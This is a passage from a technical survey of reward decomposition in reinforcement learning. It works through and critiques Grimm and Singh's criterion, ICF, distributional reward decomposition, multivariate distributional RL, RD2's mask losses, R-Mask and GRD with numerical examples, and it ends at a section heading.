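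The guarantee is weak. With γ = 0.99, a largest reward of 1 and a reward that the agent can collect only once, C cannot exceed 1, so the minimum distance the theorem guarantees is at most 0.005. Even if policy i earned the maximum at every step and policy j never earned anything, C would be about 100 and the guaranteed minimum only 0.5. The theorem therefore doesn't establish Grimm and Singh's conclusion that the policies occupy non-overlapping states.

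Their other theorem is that, under certain conditions, the best decomposition is saturated, meaning that each state's reward goes entirely to one component. The proof uses the identity J_nontrivial + J_independent = V, where V is the total environment return of all n policies, so the score equals 2·J_nontrivial − V. If the policies are held fixed and each state's reward goes entirely to the component whose policy visits that state most, J_nontrivial cannot fall and V stays the same. When the policies then adapt to their new components, J_nontrivial again cannot fall, but V may change. The saturated split therefore scores at least as well as the original unless V rises by more than twice the gain in J_nontrivial.

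The theorem therefore assumes that V changes little, which is hard to check in advance because it depends on the policies before and after the change. The proof also requires non-negative rewards, since assigning a penalty to the policy that meets it most often would lower J_nontrivial, and it sets all weights to 1, whereas the experiments use the softened minimum. A saturated split can still be trivial, because giving one component all the reward and the rest zero also assigns each reward wholly to one component. The splits that the method learned on Atari came close to saturation.

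### Penalties and resets

The softmax formula limits what the components can represent. In Monster-Treasure, an agent that meets the treasure and the monster in the same step receives 0, and any share of 0 is 0. The method could learn to put treasures in one component and collisions in the other when they happen separately, but when they coincide it has to give both components 0 instead of +2 and −2.

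The criterion also handles penalties badly. The best policy for the monster component avoids the monster, which adds nothing to J_nontrivial. If the treasure policy hits the monster, it collects a negative amount of the monster component. This lowers J_independent and raises the score, so collisions count in favour of the split. Clipping rewards at 0 avoids this on Atari, but the method then cannot discover a component for a penalty.

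The method compares policies by running all of them from the same state, so it only works if researchers can reset the environment to any state in memory. They can do this with an emulator for an old video game, but many environments, such as a kitchen where a robot has spilled something, cannot be reset. Lin and colleagues left the method out of their 2019 comparison on Atari because of this requirement.

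### Controlling features without a reward

*Independently Controllable Factors* (2017) applies a similar idea to the state and ignores the reward. Its method, ICF for short, looks for features that an agent can change one at a time. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them, produces the features f_1 to f_K. Each feature has its own policy, and training maximises its selectivity:

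sel_k = E[ |f_k(s′) − f_k(s)| / (|f_1(s′) − f_1(s)| + … + |f_K(s′) − f_K(s)|) ],

where s′ is the state after the action. If an action changes f_1 by 0.3, f_2 by 0.1 and nothing else, the selectivity of f_1 is 0.75. It would be 1 if only f_1 changed. A directed variant drops the absolute value in the numerator, so each policy has to increase its feature.

In one experiment, the agent moved a small square up, down, left or right in a 12 × 12 image. With directed selectivity, the features matched the square's horizontal and vertical position. A plain autoencoder also reconstructed the images properly but did not separate the two coordinates. The method still worked when the environment replaced up to half of the actions with a random action or no action.

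Grimm and Singh ran the directed variant on their grid with four policies. Each ICF policy repeated a single action in every state, while each of their own policies headed for a different corner. Both results fit the objectives of the methods that produced them. Moving right increases the horizontal position from almost anywhere, so a policy for that feature can ignore the state, but the way to a corner depends on where the agent is.

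They also compared the methods on three Atari games, giving ICF twice as many policies as their own method. In the table, value is the average environment return of the policies. State-dependence is the standard deviation of each action's probability across the states a policy visits, averaged over actions. It is 0 for a policy that behaves the same in every state.

| Game | Components | Value, reward split | Value, ICF | State-dependence, reward split | State-dependence, ICF |
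|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 2 | 194.06 | 109.77 | 0.161 | 0.005 |
| Pacman | 8 | 65.43 | 72.15 | 0.137 | 0.002 |
| Seaquest | 2 | 57.95 | 4.17 | 0.185 | 0.000 |
| Seaquest | 8 | 21.62 | 9.22 | 0.102 | 0.001 |
| Assault | 2 | 178.07 | 27.10 | 0.278 | 0.000 |
| Assault | 8 | 78.91 | 36.42 | 0.259 | 0.012 |

Grimm and Singh also tested three and five components, and their policies earned more than ICF's in every case except Pacman with eight components. This is unsurprising because ICF doesn't use the reward. The average for Grimm and Singh's policies falls as the number of components grows, as expected when each policy is trained on a smaller part of the reward.

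The near-zero state-dependence of ICF surprised them more. Thomas, Bengio and colleagues (2018) report in *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world* that training was unstable, that policies often settled on a single action, and that they found fewer distinct factors than they wanted. The low figures may therefore reflect a training failure as much as a difference between the two objectives. The 2017 experiments on MazeBase, a set of small two-dimensional games, also used one-step policies, which don't need to learn a route. In *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks*, Grimm, Higgins and colleagues (2019) later solved larger tasks by combining policies that each control one feature, as long as the order of the steps does not matter.

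## Can components be found inside the agent's predicted returns?

Grimm and Singh's method has to reset the game because it measures the reward each policy collects by running that policy. Many agents already predict the return from every action, so another option is to split that prediction into components. Lin and colleagues did this in 2019 with distributional reward decomposition, which trains a single policy through ordinary play and needs no resets. It builds on agents that predict the probabilities of different returns.

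### Predicting a histogram of returns

A Q-value is an average, so an action that leads to a return of 0 or 10 with equal chances has the same Q-value as an action that always leads to 5. In distributional reinforcement learning, the network predicts how likely each return is. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) introduced C51, an agent that predicts a histogram over 51 fixed values, called atoms. The atoms run from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.4. For each action the network outputs 51 numbers, and a softmax turns them into probabilities.

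Write Z(s, a) for the random return after action a in state s. Training relies on the equation

Z(s, a) = R + γ·Z(s′, a′),

where R is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action with the highest mean return there. The equals sign means that both sides have the same distribution. After a step with reward r, the algorithm moves each atom z of the next histogram to r + γz. The new value usually falls between two atoms, so the algorithm divides its probability between them, giving more to the closer one. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1, for instance, the atom at 2 moves to 2.98. Its neighbours are 2.8 and 3.2, which receive 55% and 45% of its probability. Values beyond −10 or 10 go to the nearest end. The network then learns to match the resulting histogram by minimising the cross-entropy −Σ q·log p, where q is the target probability of each atom and p is the predicted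 one. This procedure is the projected Bellman update.

C51 still picks the action with the highest mean return, yet its median score across 57 Atari games was 178% of the human baseline, compared with 79% for a standard deep Q-network. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2018) combined C51 with five other improvements and reached a median of 231%. *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that C51 usually needs many atoms and that its range often needs adjusting to the size of the rewards.

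### Adding up sub-returns

Lin and colleagues start from Rainbow and replace its single histogram per action with N histograms, one for each sub-return Z_1 to Z_N. To get the total histogram, they treat the sub-returns as independent. For two components,

P(Z_1 + Z_2 = v) = Σ_k P(Z_1 = a_k) · P(Z_2 = v − a_k),

where the a_k are the atoms. This operation is a convolution. Suppose that both sub-returns can be 0 or 1, with probabilities (0.5, 0.5) for the first and (0.8, 0.2) for the second:

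| Total return | Ways to get it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 + 0 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 + 1 or 1 + 0 | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 + 1 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |

For more components, the agent convolves the result with the next histogram, and so on.

To keep the network about as large as Rainbow's, Lin and colleagues divide the 51 atoms by the number of components, N, and round down. They also divide the range by N. With two components, each has 25 atoms from −5 to 5. With three, each has 17 atoms from about −3.3 to 3.3. In both cases the total has 49 atoms from −10 to 10.

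The projected Bellman update applies only to the total. No component has its own target, because computing one would require knowing that component's reward. The agent also chooses actions using the total, so there is only one policy. This avoids the conflict between component policies that occurred in the Hybrid Reward Architecture.

If all components computed their histograms from the same features, nothing would distinguish one from another. Lin and colleagues first tried giving each component its own slice of the features, but this did not separate the sub-returns well enough. They then gave each component a one-hot code e_i, a list of zeros with a single 1 in position i, and computed

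histogram of Z_i = f_i(ψ(s) ⊙ φ(e_i)).

Here ψ(s) is the shared list of features, φ is a small one-layer network, f_i outputs the histograms for all actions, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If the features are (2, 1, 3) and φ(e_1) is (1, 0.1, 0.5), the first component receives (2, 0.1, 1.5). Multiplying by φ(e_i) lets each component amplify some features and suppress others, but it does not determine which features belong to which component.

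### What the total histogram leaves open

Other pairs of components can produce the histogram in the table. Let each sub-return take the values 0, 1 and 2. Then

(0.4, 0.5, 0.1) ∗ (1, 0, 0) = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1, 0, 0),

where ∗ is convolution and the last two entries are the chances of totals of 3 and 4. A component that carries the entire return and another that is always 0 therefore fit the data exactly as well as the original pair. The narrower ranges prevent this only for large returns: with two components, neither can carry a return above 5 alone.

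Convolution rules out equal halves in this example because it assumes that the components vary independently, while two halves of the same random return always rise and fall together. If both components had the same probabilities (a, b) for 0 and 1, then a² would be 0.4 and b² would be 0.1. The chance of a total of 1 would then be 2ab = 0.4, but it should be 0.5.

This protection disappears when the return is predictable. If the total is certain to be 2, its histogram is a single spike, and component spikes at 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 5 and −3 all add up to it. Predicting distributions then gives little more information about the split than predicting the mean, so the method needs another criterion.

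### Pushing the components apart

The extra criterion adapts Grimm and Singh's idea that a policy for one component should not collect the others. Let a_i be the action with the highest mean sub-return for component i. For each pair of components, Lin and colleagues compare the *total* histograms of a_i and a_j:

J_ij = D(total histogram of a_i ‖ total histogram of a_j).

D is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The network minimises

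Bellman loss − λ · (sum of J_ij over all i ≠ j), with λ = 0.0001.

The divergence between the two histograms is zero if the two components have the same best action, and positive if their best actions lead to different total returns. The divergence is computed from the network's predictions, so the agent never has to follow the component policies during training.

How well the term separates the components is less clear. It depends on them only through their best actions and the total histograms. Take a submarine that can go up to rescue divers or down to shoot sharks, with these invented mean returns:

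| Split | Component 1: up, down | Component 2: up, down | Best actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescues and sharks | 0.60, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.70 | up, down |
| Equal halves | 0.35, 0.40 | 0.35, 0.40 | down, down |
| Almost nothing and almost everything | 0.01, 0.00 | 0.69, 0.80 | up, down |

All three splits have the same totals, 0.70 for up and 0.80 for down. The term favours the first split over equal halves, but it gives the last split the same score as the first if their total histograms match. A difference of 0.01 in an otherwise empty component is enough to get that score. Grimm and Singh's criterion has a similar weakness in the corridor example.

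Lin and colleagues define D as only the cross-entropy part of the divergence, −Σ p·log q, where p and q are now the two total histograms. Unlike the full divergence, cross-entropy can be above zero when the histograms are equal. It is 0.33 for two copies of (0.9, 0.1) and 0.69 for two copies of (0.5, 0.5). The network can therefore raise J_ij by making its predictions less certain, even if both components have the same best action.

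Gradient descent also cannot directly adjust which action is best, because that choice changes in jumps. The gradient of J_ij instead pushes apart the total histograms of the current best actions, which can distort the return predictions, though the small λ limits this. The components end up with different best actions in *Seaquest*, but the formula alone does not guarantee it, so the one-hot codes and the course of training probably matter too.

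### Reading rewards off the predictions

The method learns sub-returns and never computes a reward for each component. To plot such rewards, Lin and colleagues rearrange the return equation after training:

R_i = Z_i(s, a) − γ·Z_i(s′, a′),

and take the mean. If Z_i were the true sub-return of a treasure component under the agent's policy, this would give the treasure reward on average. But the training loss checks only the total, and Lin and colleagues call the individual rewards arbitrary and use them just for visualisation.

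The result can depend on what the agent does next. Suppose that γ = 0.9, the current step pays nothing, and the predicted mean sub-returns are 0.9 for each component. In the next state, staying put and surfacing both have a total of 2, but they divide it differently:

| Next action | Next sub-returns | R_1 | R_2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1, 1 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| Surface | 2, 0 | 0.9 − 1.8 = −0.9 | 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 | 0 |

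The current step's reward is zero in both components under a policy that stays, but −0.9 in one and +0.9 in the other under a policy that surfaces. A component that depends only on the current state and action could not change with the policy like this. The mean totals are consistent in both cases, so the training loss does not penalize the split.

Prediction errors also create rewards. With γ = 0.99, suppose one component's mean return jumps from 1 to 3 for a single step and then drops back, although the game gives no reward. The formula gives 1 − 0.99 × 3 = −1.97 when the return rises and 3 − 0.99 × 1 = 2.01 when it falls. In *Seaquest*, spikes without a matching reward come mainly from overestimated Q-values. The network may predict a large return as soon as a shark is level with the submarine, well before a projectile is about to hit. Overestimation is a well-known problem in Q-learning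 and, as Hessel and colleagues explain, comes from taking a maximum over estimated values.

For the same reason the plotted rewards, unlike Grimm and Singh's components, add up only approximately to the game's reward.

### Treating sub-returns as independent

Sub-returns in a game are rarely independent. An agent that survives longer collects more reward from every source, and an agent that spends its time on one source has less time for the others. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and present convolution as an approximation.

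The approximation can favour the wrong split. Suppose the agent survives half the time and then collects 1 from each of two sources, and otherwise collects nothing:

| | Total 0 | Total 1 | Total 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual probabilities | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| True components, convolved | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Everything and zero, convolved | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The true components have a cross-entropy of log 4, or about 1.39, against the actual probabilities. The trivial split has log 2, or about 0.69, which is the lowest possible value. The Bellman loss is therefore lower for the trivial split here, and a regularisation term with a weight of 0.0001 is unlikely to outweigh the difference. The agent can still choose good actions, because the mean is 1 in every row.

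Lin and colleagues also built a model without the independence assumption. For three components, it predicts the probabilities of Z_1, then those of Z_2 for each value of Z_1, then those of Z_3 for each pair of Z_1 and Z_2 values. With K atoms per component, these steps need K, K² and K³ outputs per action. To keep the network close to C51's size, they chose K = 4, which gives 64 combinations. Using 17 atoms, as in the convolution model, would have given 4,913.

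The joint model performed much worse, but the comparison also cut the number of atoms from 17 to 4. If the four atoms cover the same range, they are more than 2 apart, and Bellemare and colleagues had already found that too few atoms can lead to poor play. The experiment supports convolution as the better use of a small network. It is weak evidence about whether the dependence between sub-returns matters, so Lin and colleagues go too far in concluding from it that independence is a reasonable assumption.

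Even a well-trained joint model would not be enough to find components. It can represent two halves that always rise and fall together, so it would again allow a split into equal halves. Components are not independent in most games, but assuming they are excludes some uninformative splits.

### Joint distributions for separate rewards

Researchers have learned joint return distributions more successfully when the environment or a designer supplies each component's reward. An early example, *Distributional Multivariate Policy Evaluation and Exploration with the Bellman GAN* (2018), uses a generative adversarial network. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) replaced the histogram with 200 particles for each action. Each particle lists one possible sub-return per component, such as (2, 0) or (1, 1).

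After each step the algorithm multiplies the next state's particles by γ and adds the list of component rewards. It then compares these targets with the current particles using the maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)] + E[k(y, y′)],

where x and x′ are predicted particles, y and y′ are target particles, and k is large for particles that are close together. With a suitable k, this is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Zhang and colleagues prove that for a fixed policy, exact repeated updates converge to the true joint distribution.

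The experiments used mazes seen as images and an agent that moved at random. In one maze, taking a reward on one side cut the agent off from the other side. In another, the agent got both rewards or neither. After 1.25 million frames, the predicted particles closely matched the true distribution in each maze. Separate histograms for each component would not always distinguish such mazes. If every reward were worth 1 and the agent collected each half the time, the component histograms would be the same in both mazes, but the total would always be 1 in the first and either 0 or 2 in the second. Convolving the histograms would give probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 for totals of 0, 1 and 2 in both mazes.

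Zhang and colleagues found positively correlated sub-returns in the Atari games *Gopher* and *UpNDown*. They explain that the agent in *Gopher* has to remove holes to kill the monster. In *UpNDown*, staying alive and destroying enemy cars go together. These results bear directly on the 2019 method because Lin and colleagues had tested their convolution model on both games.

This may not matter for an agent trained only to maximize its average score, since correlations between the parts do not change the mean of the total. Zhang and colleagues' agent matched or beat the Hybrid Reward Architecture on all six Atari games they tried, but on several it did not beat a distributional agent that predicts only the total. *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* compares joint distributions by projecting them onto lines, and finds that the most accurate predictions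 do not necessarily produce the best play. One version of its method did very well on Atari despite matching return distributions poorly in earlier tests. The agent in *Momba* (Štafa, Heiskanen and colleagues, 2026) balances several known objectives by learning the distribution of their weighted total instead of the joint distribution, because its policy depends on the predictions only through that total.

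An agent needs the joint distribution when it has to meet several conditions at once. Zhang and colleagues tested agents in a maze where the red, green and blue returns all had to exceed 0.6. The agent that used the joint distribution met all three conditions significantly more often than agents that added or multiplied the separate probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the returns are independent.

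Joint distributions also take many numbers to represent. A grid with 51 atoms per component has 2,601 cells for two components and 132,651 for three. *Foundations of Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) shows that the standard convergence analysis for learning histograms from sampled steps fails with more than one component. The paper instead allows negative histogram weights, as long as all the weights sum to 1, and proves that the resulting algorithm converges.

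Particles avoid the grid but have trouble with rare events. With 128 equally weighted particles, the smallest probability above zero is 1/128, or about 0.8%, so an accident with a 0.5% chance is treated as either impossible or more likely than it is. *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Haußmann and Kandemir, 2026) adds a learned estimate of how the probability density changes from point to point, so the method can draw as many samples as needed. It estimated rare events more accurately than particle methods with the same number of particles and performed about as well on simulated robot control.

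These methods all compute their training targets from each component's reward, so they cannot find components when the environment supplies only the sum.

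## Can components be found by asking which parts of the state each one needs?

The 2019 distributional method can estimate component rewards only for steps that its own agent takes, because it derives them from that agent's predicted returns. A year later, Lin and colleagues replaced its criterion about policies with one about which parts of the state each component needs. In Monster-Treasure, the treasure and monster components each need only two of the three positions. If the total reward were instead split into two equal halves, each half would need all three. Their method, RD2 (reward decomposition with representation disentanglement), searches for components that each need little of the state but include something the others do not need. It learns a reward function for each component, so it can split the reward for any state and action, including those another agent encounters.

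### The smallest sufficient inputs

The definitions use entropy, written H(X), which measures how unpredictable a variable is. A position that is equally likely to be any of 16 squares has an entropy of log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) measures how unpredictable X still is to someone who knows Y.

A sub-state is a subset of the state's factors. For a component r_i, Lin and colleagues first collect every sub-state that predicts it as well as any sub-state can:

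M_i = { ŝ : H(r_i | ŝ, a) = the minimum of H(r_i | s̄, a) over all sub-states s̄ }

The minimum can be above zero because rewards can be partly random. The *minimal sufficient supporting sub-state* s_i is the member of M_i with the lowest entropy H(ŝ). For the treasure component, M_i contains both the full state and the pair of agent and treasure, and the pair has lower entropy.

A *K-minimal supporting reward decomposition* is then a set of K components that minimises

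H(s_1) + H(s_2) + … + H(s_K)

among all sets that add up to r and in which no sub-state contains another. To see what both conditions do, suppose that Monster-Treasure has a 4 × 4 grid and that the three positions are independent, with all squares equally likely. Each position then has 4 bits.

| Split | Inputs of each component | Total entropy | One contains the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure and monster | Agent, treasure; agent, monster | 8 + 8 = 16 | No |
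| r/2 and r/2 | All; all | 12 + 12 = 24 | Yes |
| r and 0 | All; none | 12 + 0 = 12 | Yes |
| r + f and −f | All; agent | 12 + 4 = 16 | Yes |
| Monster plus half the treasure, and the other half | All; agent, treasure | 12 + 8 = 20 | Yes |

Minimizing entropy alone would select the split into r and 0. The ban on containment excludes all four uninformative splits, and the true split has the lowest total entropy of those that remain.

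### What the definitions leave open

The true split ties for first with many others, because moving a function f of the agent's position from one component to the other changes neither their inputs nor the total of 16 bits. The definition excludes the split into r + f and −f only because −f needs nothing except the agent's position. Like other limits on inputs, the definition does not determine f when both components need that position.

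The definition also requires the objects to move. If the monster always stands on the same square, the agent's position is enough to predict a collision. The monster component's sub-state is then {agent}, a subset of the treasure component's {agent, treasure}, so the true split fails the definition. If the treasure is fixed too, both components need the same factors. Grimm and Singh's method separated four fixed rewards in the corners of a room, which a method that compares coordinates could not do. RD2 is less restricted on images, because its features belong to particular regions of the screen.

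This example shows that the criterion is less independent of policies than Lin and colleagues suggest. Entropy depends on the distribution of states, and an agent that learns from its own play generates that distribution through its policy. A reviewer of their paper asked them to specify which distributions they meant.

The number of components, K, is a further choice. The same reviewer asked whether surplus components would simply end up with empty masks and predict zero. Under the definition they cannot, because every sub-state contains the empty one. With K = 3, Monster-Treasure has to have a third component with inputs that neither of the others covers. The cheapest option is a pair such as the monster's column and the treasure's column, with 2 bits each:

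- r_1 = monster component − u(monster's column)
- r_2 = treasure component − v(treasure's column)
- r_3 = u(monster's column) + v(treasure's column)

Here u and v are arbitrary functions that cancel in the sum. The third component has no meaning in the game. Lin and colleagues used K = 2 in all their experiments. They replied that larger values work better in games with more than two sources of reward, and left choosing K automatically to future work.

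### Three losses

Finding the smallest sufficient inputs of a given component means searching through subsets, which gradient descent cannot do. RD2 reverses the order. It selects the inputs first and lets a network compute the component from them:

r_i = g_i(ŝ_i, a), where ŝ_i = ψ(s) ⊙ m_i.

ψ(s) is the list of N factors or learned features, m_i is a mask with a weight between 0 and 1 for each, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The masks and networks train together on three losses.

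**Reconstruction.** The components have to add up to the reward:

L_sum = (r − r_1 − … − r_K)²

**Size.** Each ŝ_i should have low entropy. Multiplying a continuous variable by a constant c changes its entropy by log |c|, so masking changes the entropy of the features by roughly log m_i1 + … + log m_iN. This expression is hard to train with, since a single weight near zero sends it towards minus infinity. Lin and colleagues therefore use an upper bound, the logarithm of the summed weights:

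L_mini = Σ_i log(m_i1 + … + m_iN)

The bound holds because every weight is below 1, but it is loose. For three weights of 0.5, the sum of the logarithms is −2.08 and the logarithm of the sum is 0.41.

**Exclusivity.** RD2 strengthens the ban on containment and maximises H(ŝ_i | ŝ_j), the part of one component's inputs that another's inputs do not reveal. Lin and colleagues approximate it by

L_div1 = −Σ_(i≠j) log Σ_l ReLU(m_il − m_jl),

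where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. With masks of zeros and ones, the inner sum counts the factors that component i has and component j lacks.

The alternative exclusivity loss asks how badly component j's inputs predict component i. An auxiliary network g_ij tries to reproduce r_i from ŝ_j and the action, and

L_div2 = −Σ_(i≠j) log( the smallest mean squared error that g_ij can reach ).

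The squared error is a proxy for the entropy H(r_i | ŝ_j, a). The two are equivalent up to constants if r_i is Gaussian, because the entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its variance.

A training run repeats these steps:

1. The agent plays, mostly taking the action with the highest summed Q-value, and stores each step in memory.
2. On batches from memory, the reward networks learn to lower L_sum and L_mini. With L_div2, the auxiliary networks also learn to predict each component from the others' inputs.
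3. Less often, the mask networks adjust to lower the exclusivity loss.
4. The Q-networks learn from the real total reward and, separately, from the estimated component rewards.

In step 4, RD2 uses the remedy of Juozapaitis and colleagues, which calculates every component's value on the assumption that the agent will next take the action with the highest total value.

### The losses on six coordinates

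In Monster-Treasure, ψ(s) is simply the list of six coordinates. With masks of zeros and ones, and natural logarithms, the losses are:

| Split | Size loss | Exclusive factors | Exclusivity loss L_div1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure and monster | log 4 + log 4 = 2.77 | 2 and 2 | −(log 2 + log 2) = −1.39 |
| r/2 and r/2 | log 6 + log 6 = 3.58 | 0 and 0 | ∞ |
| r and 0 | log 6 + log 0 = −∞ | 6 and 0 | ∞ |
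| r + f and −f | log 6 + log 2 = 2.48 | 4 and 0 | ∞ |
| Monster plus half the treasure, and the other half | log 6 + log 4 = 3.18 | 2 and 0 | ∞ |

The row for r and 0 contains infinities of opposite sign. If the second mask instead has a total weight of 0.001, the size loss is log 6 + log 0.001 = −5.12, which is finite but still by far the lowest. The exclusivity loss stays infinite because the first mask has a larger weight on every coordinate.

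L_div2 excludes the same four splits. In each of them, at least one component depends only on inputs that the other component also has, so the auxiliary network can reproduce it with zero error. For the true split, suppose the agent reaches the treasure in one step out of ten, wherever the agent and the monster are. The best guess from the monster's inputs is then the average, 0.2, and its mean squared error is 4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. If collisions are equally common, L_div2 is −2 log 0.36, or about 2.04.

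Neither version determines f. The size loss and L_div1 depend only on the masks, which f does not change. In L_div2, the auxiliary network receives the agent's position as input, so it can predict any f(p) exactly and the error stays at 0.36.

The exclusivity loss also matters in practice. When Lin and colleagues trained RD2 on an Atari game without it, RD2 split the reward into two equal halves. This happened because the gradient of the reconstruction loss pushes every component's output by the same amount, so components that start out alike tend to stay alike.

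### Weights that are small but not zero

The table assumes that a mask either passes a factor or blocks it. Actual weights lie in between, and a small weight does not remove information. If a mask multiplies the treasure's coordinates by 0.01, the network behind it can multiply them by 100. Compare these masks, which list the weights for the agent's, monster's and treasure's coordinates:

| Components | First mask | Second mask | Size loss | L_div1 |
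|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure and monster, hard masks | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 2.77 | −1.39 |
| Treasure and monster, soft masks | 0.01, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 2.09 | −2.07 |
| r and 0, soft masks | 1, 1, 0.01 | 0, 0, 1 | 2.08 | −2.07 |

In the last row, the first component can still use every input and can equal the whole reward, while the second has the treasure's coordinates but ignores them. Both losses are lower than for the true split with hard masks, and almost the same as for the true split with soft masks. L_div1 depends on which inputs a component may use, whether or not it uses them. L_div2 fixes this by penalizing components that are easy to predict, including one that is always zero.

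Lin and colleagues trained on Monster-Treasure with L_div1 and still found the right components, so the course of training must have favoured those components. They did see the pattern of the middle row, in which both masks kept the agent's coordinates but one gave them much larger weights than the other. They attribute this difference to L_div1.

Duplicate features cause a similar problem. Suppose the network represents each of the six coordinates twice. Two equal halves of the reward can then use one copy each, so their masks share no features even though the halves use the same information. L_div1 is −2 log 6 = −3.58, much better than the −1.39 of the true split. L_div2 is infinite, so it correctly rejects the equal halves. Lin and colleagues used L_div2 on Atari and suggested that correlated features might explain why it worked better there.

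### Masks that follow objects

For an Atari game, a convolutional network turns the screen into an 11 × 11 map, where each location has 64 features describing one region of the screen. A fixed mask over this map could not follow a monster that moves between regions. RD2 therefore computes each mask, m_i(s), from the current state, so its high weights can move with the monster. Lin and colleagues compare this to the attention mechanism in other neural networks.

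A reviewer of Lin and colleagues' paper pointed out that the entropy formula does not cover this case. Scaling by c changes the entropy by log |c| only if c is a constant, and m_i(s) varies with the features it multiplies. Lin and colleagues accepted the objection and explained that learned features are not factors, since a given feature may describe one object now and another a moment later. They wrote that a network could in principle first rearrange the features so that each position always describes the same thing, and then apply a fixed mask. They did not build this, and their claim that rearranging preserves the formula is not true in general. For example, a rearrangement that sorts the features turns both (1, 2) and (2, 1) into (1, 2) and so loses entropy.

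This gap matters because a mask that depends on the state can itself carry information. For example, if a reward depends only on the state and one feature always equals 1, the mask could give that feature a weight w of 0.9 when the reward is 2, 0.5 when it is 0, and 0.1 when it is −2. A component that receives only w can compute the whole reward as 5(w − 0.5). The mask is tiny, but the component still depends on every factor in the game. L_mini does not prevent this, so a small mask on an Atari screen is weaker evidence of a compact component than a small mask on six coordinates.

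One reviewer also found no sufficient reason for the ReLU in the exclusivity losses and, after reading the reply, wrote that a derivation of either approximation was still missing. The logarithms are also questionable. If all factors are independent and equally unpredictable, the entropy of a sub-state is proportional to the number of factors in it, not to the logarithm of that number. Sub-states with 4 and 4 factors have the same total as sub-states with 6 and 2, but log 4 + log 4 is 2.77 and log 6 + log 2 is 2.48, so the size loss is lower for the uneven split. The size loss had little weight in the Atari experiments, where its learning rate was 100,000 times smaller than that of the reconstruction loss.

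### A second test on Monster-Treasure

*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduces R-Mask, which builds on RD2's losses and adds a penalty on the sum of the mask weights. R-Mask also trains the features to ignore parts of the image that cannot cause rewards, such as the displayed score. For comparison, Q-Mask is given the true component rewards and learns only the masks.

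They ran Q-Mask and R-Mask ten times each on a 4 × 4 version of Monster-Treasure and measured how far the masks were from the ideal ones, counting a score below 1 as effective. Q-Mask averaged 0.51 (standard deviation 0.30) and R-Mask averaged 1.91 (standard deviation 1.13). R-Mask's treasure mask kept weight on the monster's coordinates. This suggests that good masks are hard to learn from the total reward even with only six coordinates, though it isn't a failed replication of RD2, because R-Mask differs from RD2.

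The component rewards were better than the masks. In one state the agent stands between the monster on its left and the treasure on its right, and R-Mask predicts:

| Move | Treasure component | Monster component | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2.29 | −0.29 | 2.00 |
| Down | 0.28 | −0.26 | 0.02 |
| Left | 0.29 | −2.19 | −1.90 |
| Up | 0.31 | −0.30 | 0.02 |

Lu and colleagues describe these estimates as accurate, but only the sums are. For every move, the treasure component is about 0.3 too high and the monster component is 0.2 to 0.3 too low. This shift is the function f, which none of the losses controls. It is small compared with a treasure worth 2, but in a task that never ended, with γ = 0.9, an extra 0.28 at every step would add 2.8 to the treasure Q-value.

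R-Mask had a different problem in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where eating an energy pill lets the player eat ghosts for a while. The masks for pills and ghosts often looked alike, probably because the two events occur close together in time, so the same parts of the screen help to predict both. Lu and colleagues say that the dependence of ghost-eating on pills violates the assumption of additivity, but the reward at each step is still a pill term plus a ghost term.

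### Rewards that arrive only at the end

RD2's masks select the factors that predict the current reward and leave out those that affect only later rewards. If a key opens the treasure room, the key's position does not affect the reward until the agent is at the treasure. A reviewer of the RD2 paper called the framework "dynamics-blind" for this reason. Lin and colleagues replied that decomposing the transitions was interesting but might require stricter assumptions about the environment.

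Zhang, Du and colleagues, in *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), learn masks for both rewards and transitions. They address a harder setting, in which the agent sees only the return R of a whole episode. Their method, Generative Return Decomposition or GRD, assumes that each step has a hidden reward

r_t = g(c ⊙ s_t, d ⊙ a_t) + noise, with R = r_1 + γ·r_2 + γ²·r_3 + …,

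where c and d are masks of zeros and ones over the dimensions of the state and the action. GRD learns a probability for every mask entry and draws zeros and ones from these probabilities during training, so a blocked dimension is really blocked. It fits g and the masks by minimising the squared difference between R and the discounted sum of predicted rewards, plus a penalty that lowers the probability of each link.

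Similar masks record which dimensions of the state and action influence each dimension of the next state. The policy then receives only the dimensions that affect the reward directly or through the next state, and it learns from the predicted rewards instead of the reward given at the end of the episode.

GRD divides the return among time steps and discards irrelevant inputs, but it has a single mask for the state rather than one for each component. In Monster-Treasure, this mask should keep all six coordinates, since each affects the reward, so it would not show that the monster and the treasure belong to separate terms. One could replace g with a sum of several masked functions, but then the division of the reward among components would be ambiguous, as well as its division among steps.

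### Does the return determine the hidden rewards?

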